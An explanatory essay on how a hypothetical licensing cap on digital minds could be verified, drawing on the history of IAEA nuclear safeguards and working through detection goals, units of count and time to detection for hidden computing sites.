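# Verifying That No Hidden Computers Are Running Unlicensed Digital Minds

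## What would have to be verified, and why hidden minds would matter

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. It might be an AI system that counts as a mind in its own right, or an emulated human brain, which is a program that reproduces one person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Software is easy to copy, and some authors expect that a society with digital minds would have to limit how many run at once. Such a cap would work through licences. Officials could easily count the licensed minds, but it would be much harder to show that nobody is running others on unreported computers. Nuclear inspectors have worked on the same kind of problem for decades.

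The arrangement is hypothetical. No state licenses digital minds, and Caviola and Saad (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025) wrote that they knew of no government or international body with a plan for their arrival. Researchers do not agree that any digital minds exist yet.

### Whether there is anything to count

In late 2026 the Los Angeles Times article *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* described a disagreement between two AI companies over whether AI systems are conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, holds that current systems are not conscious and cannot suffer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats the question as open and hired its first researcher on "model welfare" in 2024. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2020 survey of philosophers, taken before ChatGPT's release, in which 82% rejected or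 leaned against the view that AI systems of the day were conscious and about 3% accepted or leaned towards it.

More recent attempts to estimate the probability that AI is conscious have not settled the question. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined a range of leading theories of consciousness in one probabilistic model and found that the evidence counts against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) shows how much such estimates can depend on the assessor's assumptions. An assessor who reads the evidence generously puts the probability that current AI is conscious at 0.793, but the figure drops to 0.099 if the evidence stays the same and only the assessor's view of which level of description matters most changes.

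People who study the subject are more confident about the future. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, though they warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 20% chance that they will exist by 2030. The American public is more doubtful. When researchers asked 1,202 people whether a future AI could ever be conscious, 45% thought it impossible and 23% possible, according to Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide*.

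A licensing law would need a test that officials can apply before these questions are settled. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) offers one candidate, which counts a system as a digital mind if it shows several observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and the ability to learn, regardless of what is going on inside it. Inspectors could apply this test, but it is crude, and some systems that pass it may feel nothing.

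### Why copying is cheap

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined how a mind could be copied. In his scenario, engineers learn to model small parts of the brain, such as cells and synapses, without understanding the whole. They record every part and connection in one person's head and run the result as a program, much as a programmer can move old software to a new computer without knowing why it works. If they can read out the state of this simulated brain and write it back in, they can also write it into a second machine while the first keeps running. The two minds are identical at that moment and diverge afterwards.

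Copying a digital mind requires transferring its file and supplying a computer to run it. Hanson assumed 10^15 bits of memory for one brain, about 125 terabytes, which a line carrying 10 gigabits a second would transfer in roughly 28 hours. Computers are the tighter limit, but factories can keep making them as long as the new minds earn enough to pay for the hardware. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so a copy of a contract lawyer (Hanson's example) can start on contracts the day it starts running.

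If a population of a thousand digital minds doubled every month, it would pass a billion in twenty months. Nobody knows the true growth rate, which would depend on how fast factories could make chips and how much work there was for the copies. But even a far slower rate would exceed any population growth that human institutions have had to deal with.

### The argument for a cap

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would happen to humans if digital minds had at least the same moral standing and lived more cheaply. If a country of 10 million people paid each of them a basic income of 1,000 dollars a month, and 90 million digital minds arrived with an equal claim, the same fund would pay only 100 dollars each. That might keep a digital mind in comfort but would leave a human to starve. Giving the money to whoever it would sustain longest would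 leave humans with even less, since the sum that sustains a person for a day might sustain a digital mind for a year. Wages would not help humans much, because digital minds could be copied until pay fell to the cost of running one more copy. And under one person, one vote, digital minds would form an enormous majority, with control over taxes, transfers and property law.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss remedies that they think humans would accept for themselves. If people could make a baby every few minutes by putting garden waste into a reactor, states would surely step in, perhaps by requiring a bond from the parents or issuing birth permits under a quota. If people could duplicate themselves at will, a person might have to share one vote with all their duplicates. A licensed cap is a strict version of the quota. Shulman and Bostrom mention quotas as one option among several, but in that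 paper they do not work out how to enforce them.

An undeclared mind cannot collect a stipend or vote without revealing itself, so minds that stay hidden would not cause the two most vivid harms. They could still undercut wages, and they could surface later in large numbers and demand recognition. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might face limits on their political power, to reduce the incentive to make them.

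A second worry is that digital minds could themselves be abused, and secrecy makes this worse. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could create, imprison or mistreat a digital mind inside a computer with nothing visible outside. Hanson feared that an upload who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies tortured into slave labour "in various hidden corners." *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky, 2021) describes how quickly things could go badly wrong if server owners were allowed to run whatever they liked. Because such abuse could be hidden, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, including privately owned computers.

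An inspector would have to do very different things to address the two worries. In a country with millions of licensed minds, ten hidden ones make no difference to wages, but if those ten are captives, each matters as much as any other victim of a serious crime.

### Doubts about a cap

Hanson predicted the same population explosion but recommended nearly the opposite policy. He thought copying should raise total wealth even as it lowers wages, so politicians would do better to tax copies and compensate the losers than to ban copying. Uploads who copied themselves heavily would have chosen many poorer copies over one rich one, much as parents choose children over leisure. He also expected that without a world government, a ban in one country would just let another go first, and that any delay would make the change more sudden. He concedes that the plan has a weak point, because political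 systems often fail to find bargains that leave everyone better off.

His tax does not escape the inspector either. Someone would have to find the copies on which nobody had paid.

A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects to the argument from basic income. It points out that states already pay disabled people more than others because they need more, and few call this unfair. On the same principle, a state could pay humans more than digital minds. The post adds that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would live more cheaply. The disability comparison seems right, and it defeats the case for an equal stipend, but it does not protect the fund. If copying has no limit, even a tiny payment to each copy will eventually exhaust the fund. The state would have to limit the copies or refuse to pay some of them.

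Others doubt that the number of digital minds would explode. Shiller expects it to depend more on demand than on computing power. On his loose definition, it could still reach hundreds of millions by the early 2030s, though he warns that the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. Another forum post, *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, lists six ways the population might not grow to the point where everyone lives at subsistence, the first of which is a worldwide population policy. Shulman and Bostrom also raise an objection of principle to their own position, which is that a cap would deny digital minds a reproductive freedom that humans regard as their own.

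*Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* argues for a stricter rule that would prevent the creation of any digital minds for the near term, which amounts to a cap of zero. Caviola and Saad's experts were divided over a moratorium until 2040 but leaned slightly in favour. Under a cap of zero, inspectors would have no licensed minds to count, so their whole job would be to search for hidden ones.

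### Four ways to break a cap

Suppose that a country has adopted a cap all the same. Four kinds of violation could defeat it, and they leave different traces.

An undeclared site is a room or building full of computers that the owner has not reported. It is the closest equivalent to a secret uranium plant. Its computers were made in a factory, draw electricity, and give off heat that has to go somewhere.

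Hidden work on declared machines is harder to see from outside. Inspectors know about the building, and its chips match the register, but the operator gives a false account of what the chips are doing. The operator may run extra minds on spare capacity, meaning computing power that the declared work doesn't use. Electricity bills are a poor guide because inspectors already expect the building to use power.

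Minds could also run across many small devices, such as home computers, each doing a share of the work. There would be no single site to find, and the devices' owners may not know. Slow connections between the devices would limit this kind of violation, but how much is a separate question.

Stored copies are files from which someone could start a mind later. A file in storage uses no computation, so it does not breach a cap on running instances until somebody loads it. A law would therefore have to require owners to declare stored files as well. Lawful copies might be common, since Hanson expected uploads who could afford it to keep backups in case of accidents. Finding a copy would prove little unless inspectors had a list of the lawful ones.

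Bostrom and Shulman see advantages for both inspectors and people with something to hide. A digital mind acting as an inspector could search a private computer with full access, report only whether a crime was under way, and then discard its memory of everything else. But cryptography may make some things easier to hide than they are today.

### Correct and complete

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, assesses whether each state's declaration is correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what the state reported is true, and complete if the state reported everything it had to. A declaration can be entirely correct and still omit a great deal, as the agency discovered in Iraq.

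The same problem arises with digital minds. Suppose the cap is 10,000 instances and inspectors correctly count 9,000 declared ones. They then know that the total is at least 9,000, but to verify compliance they need to know that it is at most 10,000, which means that no more than 1,000 instances are undeclared. The count is no evidence of this, because they would have found the same 9,000 whether there were no undeclared instances or five million. A recount with better instruments would only make the number of declared instances more certain.

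Information about U has to come from the traces undeclared minds would leave, such as purchased chips that nobody can locate or power use that no declared user accounts for. Checking D helps a little, since repeated false declarations from an operator give inspectors a reason to look harder. Hidden work on declared machines is also a failure of completeness, even though it takes place inside a building that inspectors visit.

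### The units

Inspectors could hope to set an upper limit on U, but they would have to express it in something that instruments can measure. Computing capacity is easier to measure than the number of minds. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and it is unclear whether that makes one individual or a hundred. Speed is a further complication. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so on their view one instance running a thousand times faster than a human has as much experience in a day as a thousand instances at human speed.

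Operations per second measure how fast a computer calculates. An operation is one elementary step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. If everyone on Earth did one sum a second without sleeping, they would take about a day and a half to do what a machine running at 10^15 operations per second does in one second.

Watts measure how fast a device uses energy. An LED light bulb takes about ten.

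An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022 for AI data centres. The chip does roughly 10^15 operations a second and draws about 1,000 watts, including its share of the power for the building's cooling and other equipment. That is as much as a small electric room heater uses, and nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Newer chips do more work per watt, so they can provide the same number of H100-equivalents with less power.

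Estimates of the computing power one digital mind needs vary enormously. Hanson assumes 10^15 instructions a second, which would take about one H100-equivalent, ignoring memory. A thousand such hidden minds, running at human speed on H100s, would draw about a megawatt.

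## How nuclear inspectors learned to look for undeclared sites

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges states without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they are not making any. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), the checks apply to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, anywhere on its territory. A secret uranium plant therefore always broke the rules, but for the treaty's first two decades inspectors checked only what states had told them about.

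Nuclear inspectors worked much like auditors. Each plant kept books on the uranium and plutonium that came in and went out, and inspectors measured some of it to check the books. They put seals and cameras on the stores so that they did not have to measure everything again on the next visit. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that they followed the material rather than the bombs because getting weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is the hardest step in making a weapon. Both are also rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track.

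An audit of this kind can catch a state that removes fuel from a declared store, but it cannot detect uranium that was never declared. The agreements let the agency ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never used that power to look for an undeclared site.

### Iraq, 1991

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969. Inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to a few per cent for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. The Iraqis relied mainly on calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had used calutrons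 in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few people abroad thought to look for them.

The programme stayed hidden for about ten years, until Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to search anywhere in the country, and a defector told American officials about the calutrons. That June inspectors photographed lorries driving the machines away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July, and in September inspectors seized papers in Baghdad that described work on a bomb. One more piece came out in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected: in 1990 Iraq had started a crash plan to take the declared reactor fuel itself and use it before inspectors could react. (The search of 2002 and 2003, for weapons that Iraq no longer had, is a separate story.)

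### South Africa and North Korea

Within two years the agency had to judge two more declarations, both from states that had run nuclear plants for years before letting inspectors in.

South Africa had built six bombs and part of a seventh by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. Engineers took the weapons apart before the country joined the treaty in July 1991. It declared its enriched uranium that autumn but said nothing about bombs. Other governments had suspicions, and a Soviet satellite had spotted a test site in the Kalahari desert in 1977. But the arsenal became public only when de Klerk told parliament about it in March 1993, more than a decade after engineers built the first device.

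Inspectors then had to establish that the declared uranium was all that the country had ever enriched. They used the enrichment plant's operating records to calculate how much it could have produced, and compared the result with the declared stock and the leftover depleted uranium. The figures did not match at first, and the inspectors had to do more work on the records to resolve the discrepancy. They also interviewed staff, visited the workshops and saw the test shafts put out of use. The agency reported in 1993 that it had found nothing to suggest that the declaration was incomplete. This remains the best case of verifying a past declaration, but the conditions were unusually favorable. The government wanted to be believed and had kept its records. The amounts of enriched and depleted uranium are also physically linked, so false records would have had to match tonnes of leftover material.

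When North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, the country declared that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples and dated them. One isotope of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, and chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. American satellite photographs also showed two places that looked like undeclared waste stores. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

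A deal with the United States froze the plutonium work in 1994, but the deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of a separate effort to enrich uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Outsiders did not see inside an enrichment plant there until November 2010, when the North Koreans showed one to a visiting American scientist.

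### What the agency changed

Some reforms needed no new law. In 1992 the board confirmed the agency's power to carry out special inspections and asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Under the old rule, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

Programme 93+2 followed in 1993, named for its start year and the two years it had to produce proposals. Its first part, in 1995, used powers the agency already had, and its most important addition was environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a surface with a small cotton cloth and seals it in a bag. Laboratory analysts then search the cloth for uranium particles, many about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and measure the isotopes in single particles. If a plant has declared that it makes only reactor fuel, a particle of highly enriched uranium needs explaining. This dust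 is very hard to clean away, so a swipe can reveal work that ended years earlier. Inspectors looking for hidden minds would have no comparable tool, because a processor that ran an unlicensed mind last year keeps no residue of the work.

The second part required states to accept new obligations, which the board set out in the Model Additional Protocol of May 1997. A state that adopts it must declare not only nuclear material but also uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Under the old agreements, inspectors at Tuwaitha had no routine way to ask what happened in neighbouring buildings.

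The protocol also created complementary access, which lets inspectors visit places beyond the usual measuring points. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already on the site and want to see another building there. They can also ask to take samples at any location they name, and a state that cannot allow this must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them another way. Inspectors still cannot search anywhere they like, as they could in Iraq, and the protocol tells the agency not to check every declaration mechanically. Part of the benefit is political, because a request for complementary access can be a routine question about an inconsistency, while a special inspection amounts to an accusation. When the agency requested a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

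The agency now received many kinds of information and needed a way to decide where to look. It had largely allocated inspections by the amount of declared material, so a state with many reactors and no undeclared activities took up much of the inspectors' time. Under what the agency came to call the state-level concept, analysts consider the country as a whole. They work out how it could obtain material for a weapon, given its industry and expertise, and plan inspections to cover the most plausible routes. Russia and some other members objected that judgements about whole states could become political, and the agency published a longer explanation in 2014.

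Inspectors still use the older methods. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's own figures for 2025: nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, nearly 1,000 samples, more than 24,000 seals, nearly 1,400 cameras and over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

### Natanz, Fordow and Deir ez-Zor

The next discoveries involved states where the protocol did not apply. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear plant at Natanz, which American intelligence probably already knew about. Inspectors first visited in February 2003 and found a centrifuge plant with large underground halls under construction. Iran argued that no nuclear material had reached Natanz, so under the old 180-day rule it had not yet needed to report the plant. Inspectors pressed for access to a workshop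 in Tehran, the Kalaye Electric Company. Although Iran had renovated the building, swipes taken there picked up enriched uranium particles. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges with undeclared uranium. It had hidden its enrichment effort for about 18 years.

The case also showed that a particle's origin can be ambiguous. Swipe samples from Natanz contained highly enriched uranium, which Iran blamed on second-hand equipment from abroad. Tests on centrifuge parts from Pakistan later largely supported that explanation.

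Iran later built Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom. It had applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from late 2003 but stopped in February 2006, and most of the construction came afterwards. American, British and French intelligence services watched the site for several years. Iran wrote to the IAEA about it on 21 September 2009, apparently because it had learned that they knew, and four days later the leaders of the three countries revealed it publicly. Iran had kept the plant undeclared for roughly three years, and enrichment there had not yet begun.

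Syria's reactor near Deir ez-Zor took about six years to build, and Israel bombed it in September 2007, shortly before it could have started. Israeli intelligence had obtained photographs of the inside. The IAEA learned of the evidence only in 2008. Inspectors got one visit that year, after Syria had cleared the site and built over it. They found uranium particles, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs. The agency's board ruled in 2011 that Syria had broken its obligations, and the inquiry then stalled.

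The Syria investigation restarted after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in late 2024. By September 2026, the agency had confirmed that the building had been a reactor and that the old government had also concealed a fuel plant and a store, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*. The agency also verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected location. The Turkish newspaper Dünya, in *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*, adds that the total included 8,808 fuel rods and that the new government had reported the location in July 2026. The board closed the file on 9 September, according to Shafaq News' *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (2026).

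The reactor was discovered before it ran, but its fuel stayed undeclared for at least 19 years, through a bombing, an inspection and a formal finding of guilt, and was disclosed only after a change of government. Metal fuel rods in a store are harder to find than a reactor, which is a large building that needs cooling water.

### Does the record support optimism?

Baker claims that the older agreements repeatedly failed to detect undeclared plants, but that every associated weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Baker also claims that the strongest system, a full agreement plus the Additional Protocol, has had no known major failure and caught the few serious attempts it faced.

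The claim about the older agreements is clearly true. The claim about timing fits Iraq, Iran and Syria, and it doesn't apply to South Africa, which built its bombs before it accepted full safeguards. North Korea is harder to fit, because inspectors caught its false declaration 14 years before its first test and it still got the bomb. American analysts suspected that it already had enough plutonium for one or two weapons when inspectors arrived, but nobody outside the country has settled the question.

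The claim about the strongest system is true as far as anyone knows, but it rests on few tests. None of the states above had the protocol in force when it began the concealment it became notorious for. A state planning a secret plant has good reason not to sign. The protocol may deserve credit for that, since refusing it attracts attention. But a clean record among states that accepted the protocol is weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined cheat, and the record leaves out any failures that nobody has found.

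The protocol's reporting duty led South Korea to disclose in 2004, as it prepared its first declaration, that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. The example of Iran is less encouraging. The country applied the protocol again from January 2016 until 23 February 2021 (IAEA 2025), and during that period inspectors found uranium particles at undeclared places, including a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. But Israel had publicly identified the warehouse in 2018, using information from documents its agents had stolen. In 2025 the agency judged that the warehouse had held material or contaminated equipment from an old weapons-related programme from 2009 until 2018, so it escaped notice for about two years while the protocol applied. Baker could fairly say that this was no major failure, because nobody was building a bomb there, but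 it was still an undeclared store in a capital city under the best inspection rules available.

Baker counts voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies as part of the verification system, and its record would look much worse without them. North Korea is the only case in which the inspectors' own measurements gave the first solid proof of a false declaration. In the other cases, the first lead came from a defector, an exile group, foreign spies or the government's own admission, and inspectors then proved, measured and documented the violation. A plan to find hidden digital minds by inspection alone would therefore depend on something nuclear inspectors have seldom managed.

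### What the agency now certifies

The agency draws its strongest finding, called the broader conclusion, only for states with both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol. To draw it, the agency must find that all declared material stayed in peaceful use and must have seen no indication of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. For states with only the agreement, the agency's finding covers only declared material.

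The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the IAEA board in June 2026, reports that for 2025 the agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of the 138 states with both instruments in force and was still evaluating the evidence for the other 63. The year before, it had drawn that conclusion for 75 of 137 such states.

The evaluation can take a long time. The United Arab Emirates brought its protocol into force in 2010, and Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* reports that the country received the conclusion for the fourth year running in 2025, which puts the first in 2022. The conclusion allows the agency to streamline its inspections there. States can also lose the conclusion without being suspected of anything. The agency again could not draw it for Ukraine because the war keeps inspectors from verifying some declared material, although they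 saw no sign of misuse. For some states with little nuclear material, whose agreements still contain an outdated exemption from most inspections, the agency no longer draws any conclusion.

A licensing body for digital minds could copy this practice by reporting "we checked the declared machines" and "we saw no sign of others" as separate findings, so that a government could not present one as the other.

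### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, the agency has lost track of a stock it had already measured, whereas the cases discussed so far involve sites and material it had never known about.

Until June 2025 inspectors worked in Iran almost daily. They estimated that the country held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten weapons by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. On 12 June Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning, and the United States later joined in. According to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026), no inspector has ever seen the plant, and the agency has still not confirmed exactly where it is.

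Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. In a letter of 2 February 2026, it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). But inspectors had by then visited almost all the undamaged facilities at least once. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on uranium of this kind. A second war began on 28 February, and the IAEA (2026) told its board in June that it had stopped all field verification in Iran that month.

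The agency still has its June 2025 estimate of Iran's enriched uranium, but it cannot say how much survives, in what form or where. This applies to the 440.9 kg enriched to 60% and also to 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported in November 2026. Satellite images show vehicles coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran stored the 60% material, and activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency cannot tell what the activity is for. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group, lists other places where the uranium may be buried, including a tunnel site at Natanz and nearby Pickaxe Mountain. In a report circulated on 13 November, the agency said that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion". This does not accuse Iran of diversion,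 but it is alarming for a stock this size.

The agency has lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors base today's figure on yesterday's, and they cannot restore it just by going back. They would have to do something close to what they did in South Africa: obtain a fresh declaration, measure what remains, and account for any shortfall, though some of the material may be under rubble. The agency has already asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium.

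Nuclear inspectors can rely on conservation of matter. If they weigh the uranium and find all of it, they know that none of it is elsewhere. The same check would fail for a stored digital mind, because someone could have copied the file while nobody was watching and left the original intact.

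## Detection goals: how many hidden minds, found how soon, with what confidence

Inspectors cannot promise to find every small or brief violation, so someone has to decide beforehand which ones they must not miss. The model safeguards agreement of 1972 gives nuclear inspectors the task of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but contains no figures for how much is significant, how soon is timely or how likely detection should be. A body that licensed digital minds would have to set similar figures, and they would depend heavily on why it capped the number of minds.

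### How the IAEA chose its figures

A group of technical advisers proposed the figures in 1977. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, stresses that the advisers offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and that the agency accepted them as such. The figures have since become a standard part of the agency's glossary.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make one bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). Both figures allow for losses during manufacture, so a bomb may contain less. Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% enriched uranium contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, which is the basis for the estimate of ten weapons.

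The conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for the same materials inside used reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. It assumes the state has already built the workshops, rehearsed with substitute materials and tested the rest of the bomb. Cochran finds the shortest estimate realistic. He calculates that in 1945 Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

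The detection time is the longest that a diversion may go unnoticed. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA wrote that this time should roughly match the conversion time, and gave goals of one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. The agency can allow more time in states for which it has drawn the broader conclusion.

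The detection probability is the chance that inspectors discover a diversion of a given amount of nuclear material if it has happened. The International Atomic Energy Agency commonly plans for 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the case. It also limits the false alarm probability, the chance that its measurements indicate a loss when nothing is missing, usually to 5% or less.

Cochran thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. He uses estimates from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, which calculated that a skilled designer could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium. He also finds the one-month goal odd, because a month is longer than a state needs to make the bomb parts but too short for diplomats to stop it. He adds that tight budgets and reluctant member states keep inspections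 less frequent than even these goals require.

### What to count

Plutonium can be measured in kilograms without dispute, but digital minds could be measured in at least three units: running instances, subjective years lived, and computing capacity.

Instances are the obvious unit to count, because a licence would cover them. This works fairly well for emulated brains, since each running copy of a person is one more person, but badly for AI systems. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates philosophers have proposed: the model itself, the model as it runs on particular hardware, a "virtual" instance that need not stay on one machine, and a thread, meaning a series of instances that hand a conversation on from one to the next. David Chalmers favours the thread. Jonathan Birch rejects all of them, because only the transcript and the similarity of the model's weights connect one step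 of a conversation to the next, and he thinks that connection is far too weak to make one mind.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) begins with a fictional AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and asks whether that makes one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. A court that could examine the instances might manage that, but an inspector trying to work out how many minds a locked building contains could not. Even for an expert survey, Caviola and Saad struggled to find a suitable rule for telling one digital mind from two. They asked instead when the collective welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of a thousand humans, a million, and so on.

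A law could also give some minds less weight than others. Shiller suggests a rough scale on which a system scores 1 to 3 on each of five traits and its weight rises with the square of the total. A system with a total of 10 counts about twice as much as one with 7. Officials might use a scale like this when they license a mind they can interview, but they could not use it on minds they have not found.

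Computing capacity avoids most of these disputes. Running a mind at ten times human speed takes roughly ten times the operations per second, so capacity tracks subjective time as Bostrom and Shulman measure it. An inspector who knows a hidden site's capacity and how long it has run can therefore estimate the subjective years lived there without knowing how the operator divided them among minds. The estimate depends on how much computing one mind needs, which is uncertain and will probably fall as software improves.

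Computing capacity does not determine the number of minds. The same chips could hold a thousand fast minds or ten thousand ordinary ones, and only the number of minds matters for voting.

### How many are too many

The right unit for a detection goal depends on the harm. Votes and stipends go to individuals, so a cap that protects elections and public budgets has to count instances. Wages depend on how much work digital minds do, which computing capacity tracks more closely. For abuse, subjective years measure how much the victims go through, though abusing even one mind is already a crime.

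The harm to wages and budgets has no natural threshold like the minimum amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Each extra worker lowers wages by a little, so legislators would have to choose how much cheating to tolerate. Suppose a country of 10 million people caps digital minds at one million, and its parliament tolerates a 1% overshoot. The significant quantity is then 10,000 minds. On Hanson's figure of about one H100-equivalent per mind, they would need a site that draws 10 megawatts.

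Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that this is also about the smallest site that outsiders can find fairly reliably if nobody has tried to hide it. They call the size at which a detection method stops working its enforcement breaking point. A government should choose its significant quantity before asking what its inspectors can detect, rather than setting it at the breaking point so that they always meet their goal. The IAEA started from one bomb and worked out how much material it took, though Cochran argues that its answer was too high.

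For a population cap, the quantity to detect should include the minds that hidden hardware could run as well as those it is running. An operator with 10,000 undeclared chips and five running minds has barely exceeded the cap but could far exceed it by the next day. Counting stored files would not help much, since one file can start as many instances as there are machines to run them.

Proposals for AI treaties already contain thresholds of this kind, though they are meant to stop dangerous AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which give figures. Two would ban computing clusters above 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents and require a licence for clusters of at least 100 or 1,000. The strictest would monitor any cluster of 16 H100s or more. On Hanson's figure, a cluster of 15 H100s, just below that limit, could run 15 minds.

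When the purpose is to protect individual minds, the significant quantity is one. This threshold does not oblige a state to inspect everything. Every kidnapping matters, but no state searches every house for captives. Police wait for somebody to report a missing person and then look hard. However, a kidnapped human usually has relatives who notice, while a copied mind may have nobody who knows that the copy exists, because the original may be at home and well.

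A licensing body could publish two goals, one for large breaches with a high detection probability and one for single minds with a much lower probability. Publishing the lower probability would at least be honest. Existing work on AI treaties mostly does not address small cases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) covers only activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. It explains that checks on small users would intrude on ordinary consumers' hardware, and that methods based on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

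### How soon

A state that diverts plutonium metal needs a week or more to make a bomb from it. If inspectors notice the diversion in that time, the state can still return the metal.

Inspectors would have almost no warning before someone starts running a stored copy of a digital mind. If one brain takes up 125 terabytes, as Hanson's assumption implies, a single fast drive reading 5 gigabytes a second would load it in about seven hours, and twenty such drives working together would take about 20 minutes. If somebody intends to abuse the mind, the harm starts as soon as it runs. Inspectors cannot arrive before then, so choosing a detection time means deciding how much harm to accept.

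A thousand hidden minds running at ten times human speed would together live 10,000 days, or about 27 years, in every calendar day. If the detection goal were 90 days, close to the IAEA's goal for used fuel, they could live about 2,500 years in total before inspectors missed the goal. With a 30-day goal, they could live about 820 years. To keep the total below one human lifetime of 80 years, inspectors would have to find the site in less than three days, and to keep it below one year, in less than an hour.

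Those figures assume that the first check succeeds. Suppose instead that inspectors come every 90 days, that each visit has a 50% chance of finding the site, and that the violation begins at a random moment between visits. The first visit comes 45 days after the violation begins, on average, and inspectors fail an average of once before they succeed, so detection takes an average of 135 days, or about 3,700 subjective years. Frequent weak checks can find a site sooner than rare thorough ones. Visits every nine days with only a 20% chance of success would take about 40 days on average, while quarterly visits with a 90% chance would take 55.

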